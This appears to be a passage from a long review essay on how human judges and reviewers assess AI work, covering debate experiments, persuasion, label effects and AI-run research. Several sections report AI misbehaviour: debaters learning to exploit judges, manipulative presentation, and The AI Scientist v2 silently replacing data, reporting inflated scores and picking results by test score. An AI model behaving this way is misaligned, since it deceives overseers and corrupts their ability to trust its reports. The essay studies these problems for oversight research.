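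Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistaken judges. Its advantage came from misleading fewer judges who were already right, probably because one debater always defended their answer. Mistaken judges also had a debater on their side, and in both experiments more than half of them kept their answers after a debate.

Reluctance to lose face could explain some of this, but so could the judges' priors. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, 62% of mistaken judges with low initial confidence changed to the right answer, compared with 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. The formula predicts such a decline even if every judge has the same *w*, because a more confident judge needs stronger evidence to cross the midpoint. An experiment would have to find a lower *w*, not just fewer corrections, to show that pride played a part.

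Judges also often changed their answers when they heard only one side, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance. When their consultant argued against a judge's recorded answer, the judge switched in about 60% of the 223 sessions. Judges switched 75% of the time when the consultant was right and 51% when it was wrong. Switching may not have embarrassed them much, since no colleague or manager was watching.

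Carro and colleagues' results are less certain than the 16-point rise suggests. The judges who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the improvement might have come from people guessing again. Their final score of 53 out of 92 is also not clearly better than chance by itself. However, 19 people changed from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong, which would be unlikely if they were just guessing again.

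In another condition, Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate, answer privately and then discuss the question in a small online group. Accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it, and only about a tenth of the participants changed their answers. People may have been unwilling to back down after defending a view in front of others, or they may have heard nothing new. Voting worked better, at least compared with the same groups' verdicts before the debate. When the researchers combined the private answers of three people who had read the same debate, the majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. If wounded pride swayed one judge, the other two could outvote that judge, but voting would not correct for a reaction that most judges shared.

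### Winning through presentation

A judge also has to resist arguments that sound better than they are. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater could gain votes through presentation alone. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In every debate, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each gave three speeches, which set out the scene, made the accusation and answered the opponent.

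The researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways. One way, anchoring, repeated information from early in the debate to keep the judge's attention on it. The others added logical fallacies, added professional-sounding jargon, or made the text longer. The researchers used each manipulation to help the true side in some debates and the false side in others, with two versions of each. Including one unaltered debate per story, there were 68 debates.

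Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned an extra $0.50 for identifying the culprit. The manipulations moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2.

| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
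| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Greater length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect. With about 80 judges planned for each manipulation, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so it could not show whether some worked better than others.

The average shift probably overstates the effect of arbitrary jargon or padding. Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six AI judges. They kept the debate only if at least one AI judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. But this selection makes the experiment a better model of training, because training also favours whatever persuades a judge.

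Liu and colleagues told the models to use these tricks, so their results don't show whether training would produce them. Evidence from AI judges is mixed. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate training makes models less likely to exploit flaws in how an AI judge rewards them. They also describe an experiment in which debate training improved mathematical answers, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

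Judges who recognised the manipulation seemed to resist it. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But Liu and colleagues asked about manipulation only after the verdict, so some judges may have rejected a side for other reasons and then been more willing to call it biased. Warning a random half of the judges beforehand would show whether recognition protects them.

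Judges were right 63% of the time when the model accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. However, the order never changed within a story, and the model accusing the culprit spoke first in two of the four stories. Those two may have been easier. Running each story in both orders would show whether speaking order affects accuracy.

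Distrust might make a judge more vulnerable to presentation. The shift in Liu and colleagues' experiment corresponds to about 0.35 in log-odds, which is small compared with net evidence of +2, but a judge with a *w* of 0.4 counts that evidence as only 0.8. If her distrust makes her discount the models' reasons but not the impression left by fluent prose, presentation will account for a larger share of her verdict. This is a conjecture, because Liu and colleagues did not measure distrust.

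### AI that argues better than experts

Judges will increasingly face models that are more persuasive than any person they have met. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a persuader and then rated their agreement again. AI moved them 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. The debaters included four world champions, and coaching against the AI did not close the gap.

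The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were about as likely to think their partner had made things up whether few or many of the partner's claims were false.

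These conversations were closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody argued the other side. If judges can't spot false claims themselves, they depend on the opposing model to expose them, even though the effects of two equally persuasive models might otherwise cancel out. A model that makes 37 claims may leave its opponent too little space to answer them all. Limiting the length of speeches helps, and Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words for a whole debate.

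Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who know that an AI is correcting them, as a judge in an AI debate does.

### Whether judging a debate is less threatening

Debate could reduce status threat by requiring the overseer to be good at weighing evidence rather than at the subject under debate. A court judge can rule on a dispute between two engineers without feeling inadequate as an engineer. Tesser's model implies that a chemist who takes pride mainly in weighing evidence may not mind that both AIs know more chemistry. Debate also leaves no override rate for a manager to monitor, because every verdict agrees with one AI and rejects the other.

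Reports from the judges in Michael and colleagues' study offer a little support for this view. The judges said judging human consultancies felt considerably harder than judging human debates, because they couldn't tell whether a lone consultant was lying or hiding something. But an easier task isn't necessarily less humiliating, and these judges were assessing other people rather than AI models.

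Debate could equally make the threat worse. The chemist now faces two systems that outperform her, and each can explain at length why the other's argument, which had just convinced her, is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found that debate helps AI judges only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the same is true of people, the gap in ability that makes debate useful might also make a judge feel outclassed.

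Experts may feel this more strongly than the judges studied so far, none of whom were chosen for their expertise in the subject under debate. Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited non-experts, and the judges of the science fiction debates couldn't read the stories. Not knowing the plot of a story they hadn't read was no threat to their professional pride. An expert also starts with a stronger prior, so a low *w* would affect her verdicts more than a non-expert's.

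### A test of threat in debate judges

No debate experiment found so far has varied how threatened the judge feels. Researchers could test this by giving chemists chemistry questions with known answers. Each chemist would first record an answer and a probability, then receive randomly assigned encouraging or discouraging feedback on an unrelated skill. Half the chemists would then read one model's case for an answer, and half would read a debate containing the same case and an opponent's reply.

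To measure *w*, the researchers would randomly include or remove a decisive piece of evidence from each side's argument. The more a chemist's log-odds change when the evidence is present, the more weight she gives to that side. The possible reactions to threat would then look different:

| Reaction to threat | Expected result among discouraged chemists |
|---|---|
| Distrust of AI argument in general | Less weight on both sides, so verdicts stay closer to first answers |
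| Protecting a recorded answer | Less weight only on the side that contradicts the first answer |
| Giving up | Less reading time, less weight on decisive evidence and more influence from length or jargon |

If debate makes the judge's position less threatening, discouraging feedback should reduce *w* less among chemists who read a debate than among those who read a single case. If facing two superior systems makes the position more threatening, the reduction should be larger. Asking the chemists how competent they felt would help confirm that the feedback had worked.

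The researchers could also tell a random half of the chemists that a colleague would see their first answers beside their final verdicts. If people cling to their first answers because they worry about how they look to others, the chemists who were told this should give less weight to the opposing side, even if they received encouraging feedback.

Such a study would need far more verdicts than Liu and colleagues collected, because it compares differences between groups instead of one average shift. Having each chemist judge 20 or 30 debates would help, provided that she didn't learn the right answers. If she did, she would find out how good the debaters were, and the researchers could no longer separate her reaction to threat from a sensible change in how much she trusted them.

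## Reviewing research done with AI

Someone who reviews a research paper usually has to find the errors herself, often in a few hours and without the data, whereas in a debate one model points out the other's errors. If she reads in the paper that AI did much of the work, she may trust the paper less, or resent it. These attitudes can affect her verdict most when the paper's quality is hard to judge.

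### How many errors reviewers find

In trials where researchers planted errors in manuscripts, human reviewers caught only about a quarter to a third of them. Reviewers also disagree about which papers deserve publication. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each committee had picked a quarter of the papers at random, it would have rejected three quarters of the other's choices.

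If a reviewer would have missed most errors anyway, finding none tells her little. Suppose that before reading a paper she thinks it has a chance *p* of containing a serious error, and that she catches a share *s* of such errors. If she never sees an error where there is none, then:

chance of a serious error after a clean review = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*]

Suppose a chemist expects a serious error in 20% of papers by people and 60% of papers by AI. The table shows what she should believe after reading one of each and finding nothing wrong.

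| Share of errors she catches | Paper by people | Paper by AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| 30% | 15% | 51% | 36 points |
| 90% | 2% | 13% | 11 points |

A reviewer with a typical detection rate closes only about 4 points of the 40-point gap between her two expectations by reading the papers. Her low opinion of AI papers could come from good evidence or from hurt pride, and a weak review would do little to correct it either way. This fits Antoniou's model, in which bias from beliefs about a source shrinks as the quality of the work becomes easier to see.

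AI tools may catch more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewers, some of which were the same model at different settings. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure they took.

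These results are not directly comparable with the human trials, which used different papers and errors. Litvak also did not measure false alarms. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and a reviewer who objects to more sentences will tend to catch more errors even if many of the objections are wrong.

### Labels on fiction

A label effect is a change in how people rate a piece of work, caused only by telling them that AI made it. People like the same paintings less when they think AI made them, but results for written text are less consistent.

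Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 exercises from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two versions better matched a given style. Some saw no author names, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped.

| Names shown | People who chose the AI's version | AI judges that chose the AI's version |
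|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the names changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' choices by 34.3. But the human label named Queneau, and readers could reasonably defer to the inventor of the exercises on how they should sound. Haverals and Martin got similar results with plainer labels, such as "AI-authored", but tested these only on AI judges.

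The AI judges marked down work labeled as AI-written more heavily than people did, even though a language model presumably has no professional pride to protect. This is a reason not to treat every label effect as status threat. Haverals and Martin suggest that models absorbed the bias from people during training. If so, it could still come partly from people's feelings of threat, but it could equally come from a belief that machines write badly.

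*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that naming a human or an AI as a story's author did not reliably change readers' ratings. Each of 254 people read one of two short stories by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the author given as a named human, given as Claude, or left out. The average rating, on a seven-point scale combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story, was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with the AI's and 4.37 with none. None of these differences was statistically significant.

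Todasco and Cesare's experiment was too small to rule out a modest penalty. Calculated from the published averages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two named groups runs from about −0.24 to 0.64 points, which includes a penalty as large as the one Haverals and Martin found. Haverals and Martin's participants also compared two passages side by side, where even a slight preference can decide the choice, whereas Todasco and Cesare's participants each rated a single story.

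The label did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. Their average estimate, calculated to limit the influence of extreme answers, was 148 minutes for the human author and 6 minutes for the AI. People who thought a story had taken longer also tended to enjoy it more. Those with unfavourable attitudes to AI were less willing to recommend a story with the AI's name on it than one with the human's, but people with favourable attitudes were not. Some readers can therefore penalise AI work even when the average effect is near zero. If the same happens in peer review, an author's chances could depend on which reviewers the editor picks.

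### Writers who preferred the AI's work

Lay readers have little at stake when they rate a story. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) studied people with much more at stake. They had 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, and three language models write short passages in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. The writers then compared passages without knowing who had written them.

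When the models had only instructions and examples, the writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers trained models on the authors' complete works, the writers preferred the AI's passage 62% of the time. The researchers then told the writers what they had chosen and interviewed 21 of them.

Some of the writers questioned the criteria they had used, and some doubted their own expertise. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some came to think that the purpose of writing was the process and the intention behind it rather than the quality of the result.

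This is closer to ego threat than an imagined poker game is, because experts learned from their own choices that AI could beat people at a skill they had spent years developing. Their reactions also resemble ones that psychologists have predicted. Under Tesser's model, people may care less about a skill after someone outperforms them at it, and valuing writing for its process rather than its result would be an example. An overseer who loses trust in their own judgment might instead stop checking the AI's work.

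However, the writers learned the truth only after making their choices, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon did not have them judge any more passages after that. The interviews therefore don't show whether the experience made them harsher or more lenient judges. A change of criteria is also not necessarily defensive, since a writer may sincerely conclude that she had been rewarding polish. A second round of comparisons, with some passages labelled and some not, would show whether the experience changed the writers' judgments or only their opinion of themselves.

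### Labels on research papers

Conferences increasingly require authors to state how they used AI, so reviewers often see something like an AI label. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested how such statements affect AI reviewers. The researchers took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and changed only the section on AI use. Six AI reviewers then rated the versions from 0 to 10, producing 23,652 reviews.

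Telling reviewers that AI had helped with writing, code or research ideas made no significant difference to their ratings. But every reviewer gave lower average ratings, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points, when told that AI had done everything. Three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, telling reviewers about the agent's role usually led to the rejection of 8 to 18% of accepted papers, in addition to those that would have been rejected just from being reviewed again.

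The statement that AI had done everything was also the only one disclosing AI use that did not say the authors took responsibility for the paper. Some of the penalty may therefore be for a lack of accountability. Leysen and colleagues used one wording for each level of AI use, so they cannot separate this effect from that of the AI use itself.

They argue that a reviewer who doubts AI-run experiments should examine the evidence, code and data more closely instead of lowering the rating just because the paper disclosed AI use. There is some reason to lower the rating when reviewers miss most errors. If papers written entirely by AI contain more hidden mistakes, a reviewer who ignores the source throws away information. But a conference that lowers ratings for disclosure encourages authors to hide their use of AI. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that, in early 2025, about 40 journal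 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. The three closest studies each tested something slightly different.

Leysen and colleagues describe a study in which Akpinar and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning experts three versions of a paper's abstract, one written by people, one generated by a language model, and one edited by a model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than did experts who had to guess, and they most often chose the AI-edited version. This is evidence against a general dislike of AI among experts, but reading an abstract is a much smaller task than judging a paper's methods, and the experts' answers had no consequences.

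In Hazra, Majumder and colleagues' (2026) *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, 297 people with a background in computer science edited abstracts for an imaginary conference. Some started from the published abstract and others from one written by GPT-4o. A panel of 159 reviewers, most of them graduate students, then compared the edited abstracts with the published ones. The source of the draft made no difference to their decisions. The reviewers never learned the source, so the study shows that AI drafts could be as acceptable as human ones but doesn't show whether reviewers would ignore a label. Reviewers also earned a bonus for agreeing with each other, which discouraged them from acting on an unusual dislike of the style.

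The editors' behaviour in the same study is more informative about labels. When they did not know the source, they changed the human-written drafts more than the AI-written ones. Knowing the source made them change the human drafts less but had little effect on how much they changed the AI drafts. They did not respond to the AI label by rewriting the text heavily, as they might have if they had wanted to prove themselves superior to the AI.

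According to Leysen and colleagues, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) found that human reviewers in real peer review gave lower ratings to weak papers in which software detected AI-written text, but rated strong papers the same with or without it. This pattern fits a reviewer who sees careless AI prose as further evidence of a careless paper. If the cause were simply threat, ratings of strong papers should have dropped at least as much, because those are the papers that might make a reviewer feel outperformed. But nobody randomly assigned AI text to papers, so the weak papers that contained it may have been worse in other ways, and reviewers may not have noticed it in the strong ones.

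### Experts judging AI's answers to their own questions

Ego threat should be strongest when a researcher judges an AI's attempt at the question she is working on herself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by taking the main questions from two unpublished papers and giving each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model and access to powerful computers. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference.

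Both reviewers rejected the work. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the detection paper scored 1. Their objections were specific enough for others to check:

- The agents relied on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data, and the reviewers thought these too narrow to support the conclusions.
- The detection agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours and then argued that no method of the kind could work.
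- The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions their own way, and are coauthors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A reviewer in this position could reject a paper because she felt threatened by it, because its approach differed from hers, or because it was bad.

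Several facts suggest that the papers really were bad. The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those systems found many of the same faults. In up to 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The human reviewers also gave the agents some credit, which people who wanted to belittle a rival would have had little reason to do. They were impressed by how the agents surveyed earlier research, and they recognised the agents' first ideas as similar to their own early ones. One of them gave the personas paper 3 out of 4 for originality.

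The agents' AI reviewer mostly returned "weak reject", while the human reviewers chose "reject" and "strong reject". The AI may have been too lenient or the people too strict, and we can't tell from the ratings which. Because both papers were poor, the study also can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

Blind review would help separate the explanations. The researchers could ask specialists who had not worked on the questions to review papers by the agents and by people on the same questions, all in the same format. The researchers would tell only some of the specialists which papers AI had written. The difference between the two groups' reviews would measure the effect of knowing that AI wrote a paper. Comparing both groups' reviews with the original authors' reviews would show how much having one's own answer matters. The original authors would be hard to blind,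 since they would recognise their own paper and could guess where another one came from.

Even then, the experiment would be a weak test of status threat unless an agent's answer was at least as good as the author's, which is more likely with models newer than Opus 4.8. Nobody in this study had to admit that an agent had outperformed them.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection task with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, Codex, and it did little better. The model ran experiments too small to support firm conclusions, made no novel contribution and produced a draft with badly formatted figures. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Unlike the first agent, which had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to its data, it found and used a real example of the problem.

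These faults resemble those of the first agents, so they are probably not peculiar to one model. But the same team assessed the second run, so it does not show what a neutral judge would have concluded. AI graders would not necessarily be neutral either, since Leysen and colleagues cite research in which language models favoured their own output when acting as judges.

### Proofs that a computer checks

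In mathematics, software can replace part of a reviewer's judgment. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step. The reviewer then doesn't have to look for gaps in the argument or decide whether she trusts the author.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved in 88 hours that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026). A computer will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so a person still has to check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians think it means. But reading one statement is far easier than reading a 166-page report.

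Disagreement then moved to the result's importance and who deserved credit for it, neither of which a program can check. Its importance was disputed because many mathematicians had cared more about the version of the problem without an outside force. The dispute over credit involved the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working towards the same result with Levent Alpöge, using AI models. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing about their progress. OpenAI denies that his prompts to its coding tool influenced the work. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, said that it would assign credit under its own rules.

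Status threat could affect these judgments even though it can't make a checked proof wrong. A mathematician who feels outperformed might call the result unimportant or say that the key idea was already known. Either objection could still be correct. In the same month, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal signed a declaration that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as benchmarks. Critics would have to answer the declaration's reasons whether or not some signatories also felt threatened.

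To test for status threat, researchers could ask mathematicians to rate the importance and originality of little-known theorems whose proofs a computer has checked. For each theorem, they would tell a random half of the mathematicians that a person had proved it and the other half that AI had. Everyone would know that the proof was correct, so doubts about errors could not explain a lower rating for AI. Some mathematicians might still expect an AI proof to borrow more from earlier work, so the researchers could give everyone the same summary of what was already known. Any remaining difference would be much better evidence of dislike of AI than the label effects found so far.

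Gusev and Bernal Neira had AI agents work for a few weeks in several areas of optimisation and physical science. The agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs. A proof assistant has checked several of the results, but people still have to review the rest.

The number of known errors is a poor guide to the quality of research done with AI. Suppose a company releases 700 AI-written manuscripts and withdraws three the next day because of a mistake. The true error rate could be higher than 0.4%, because people have had only one day to read the manuscripts, but the withdrawals alone are not a reason to distrust the rest. Whether reviewers remember the three or the other 697 may depend on whether they were already hostile to AI or impressed by it. A better measure would be the share of manuscripts found to contain errors when specialists carefully read a random sample.

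Researchers lack the time to read AI output carefully. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that fully reviewing their agents' output would take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. A program can check that a conclusion about a chemical reaction follows from the measurements, but not that the chemist took the measurements properly.

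### Hiding the source and opening the records

Blind review prevents a label effect by withholding the label. It works best when a reviewer cannot guess the source, and Hazra and colleagues note that people cannot reliably tell AI text from human text. However, knowing the source can help a reviewer decide what to check, because AI systems make some mistakes that do not show in a finished paper.

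Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such mistakes in two systems that carry out research from idea to manuscript, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In one test, they gave the systems data with 20% of the answers deliberately made wrong, so a valid method should score about 80% at most. Two runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. The system had replaced or cut down the data it was supposed to use, and its papers did not always mention such changes.

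In another test, The AI Scientist v2 had to choose which of five experiments to pursue. Luo and colleagues arranged the results so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best score on the final test. The system chose that experiment 49% of the time, compared with never when the scores agreed. Choosing by the final test score makes a method look better than it is, and a reader of the system's paper would see only the winning result.

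Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four such flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 cases, half with the flaw and half without, and added some of the flaws by hand. The auditor had only the paper in one condition, and in the other it also had the system's code and the logs of everything the system had done. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates using the report's signal detection formulas, with a flagged paper treated as a rejected one.

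| Auditor's material | Flawed work flagged | Sound work flagged | Accuracy | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Readiness to reject (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% | 1.31 | 0.13 |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code greatly increased its sensitivity and barely changed how ready it was to object, which is better than making a reviewer more suspicious. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 version of the study with a similar gap, in which accuracy was 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the records.

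These figures come from an AI auditor that was told which flaw to look for in each case, so they don't show how well a human reviewer would do. A person may not have time to read the logs of hundreds of experiments. The auditor's warnings would often be wrong where flaws are rare. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a particular flaw, an auditor with the rates in the table would flag about 78 of them and 270 papers without it, so only 22% of its warnings would be right. A reviewer should therefore check the relevant lines of code before counting a warning against the paper.

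A journal could combine blinding with access to the records. A reviewer would first rate the paper without knowing how much AI had done. She would then see the statement on AI use, the logs and the code, and could change her rating if she gave a reason. A lower rating would be justified if she found that the system had replaced its data, but if she pointed to nothing new, the editor would have evidence of a label effect in that review. Collecting a rating before disclosure would also let journals measure this effect on human reviewers, which Leysen and colleagues found nobody had tested.

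Nobody seems to have tested this procedure either, and it could make reviewers worry about their image. A reviewer who had praised a paper might be embarrassed to learn that AI wrote it, just as some of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's writers were shaken by their own choices. She might then search the logs for an excuse to change her mind. Editors could reduce the pressure by keeping first ratings confidential.

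### AI reviewers as assistants

An AI reviewer could do some of the searching that people don't have time for. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from both the journals' human reviewers and AI. The scientists judged whether each one was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence.

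On a measure that combined all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated person, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the problems they raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned. Their advantage may come partly from being limited to five criticisms per paper. People made almost nine on average, and would probably also score higher if limited to their best five.

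The result matters for status threat because the scientists were rating criticism in their own fields. If they could tell which comments came from AI and felt threatened by them, we would expect them to underrate those comments. GPT-5.2 still scored highest. Bias may have reduced its lead, but it did not stop these experts from recognising good work by an AI.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless recommend using AI alongside human reviewers rather than in place of them. The AI reviewers often misunderstood the conventions of a specialised field, lost track of details in long documents and exaggerated minor problems. Two different AI reviewers also overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two people, so adding AI reviewers brings fewer new points than adding people.

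AI reviewers can also be easy to fool. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents wrote papers about research they had never done, and AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Some of the systems noted signs of misconduct but still gave the paper a passing score, so an editor who read only the score would miss the warning.

Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how careless review could spread without anyone feeling threatened. Authors choose between exploratory research and papers designed mainly to get accepted. Reviewers choose between careful checks and superficial ones. If *x* is the share of authors who write for acceptance and *y* is the share of reviews that are superficial, then:

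author's gain from writing for acceptance = *α* + *βy*

reviewer's gain from a superficial review = *γ* + *κx*

If *α* is −2, *β* is 5, *γ* is −3 and *κ* is 5, authors do better by writing for acceptance when more than 40% of reviews are superficial, and reviewers do better by reviewing superficially when more than 60% of authors write for acceptance. If both shares are above these limits, they keep rising because each group's behaviour gives the other a reason to continue, and if both are below, they keep falling. These numbers are only an illustration, and the model does not predict what any real conference will do.

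By making research easier to produce, AI makes the worse outcome more likely, because writing for acceptance takes less effort and reviewers have more papers to read. Journals could counter this by paying reviewers for careful checks or auditing a random sample of papers in depth. In the model, even a temporary programme can have a lasting effect if it brings both shares below their limits before it ends.
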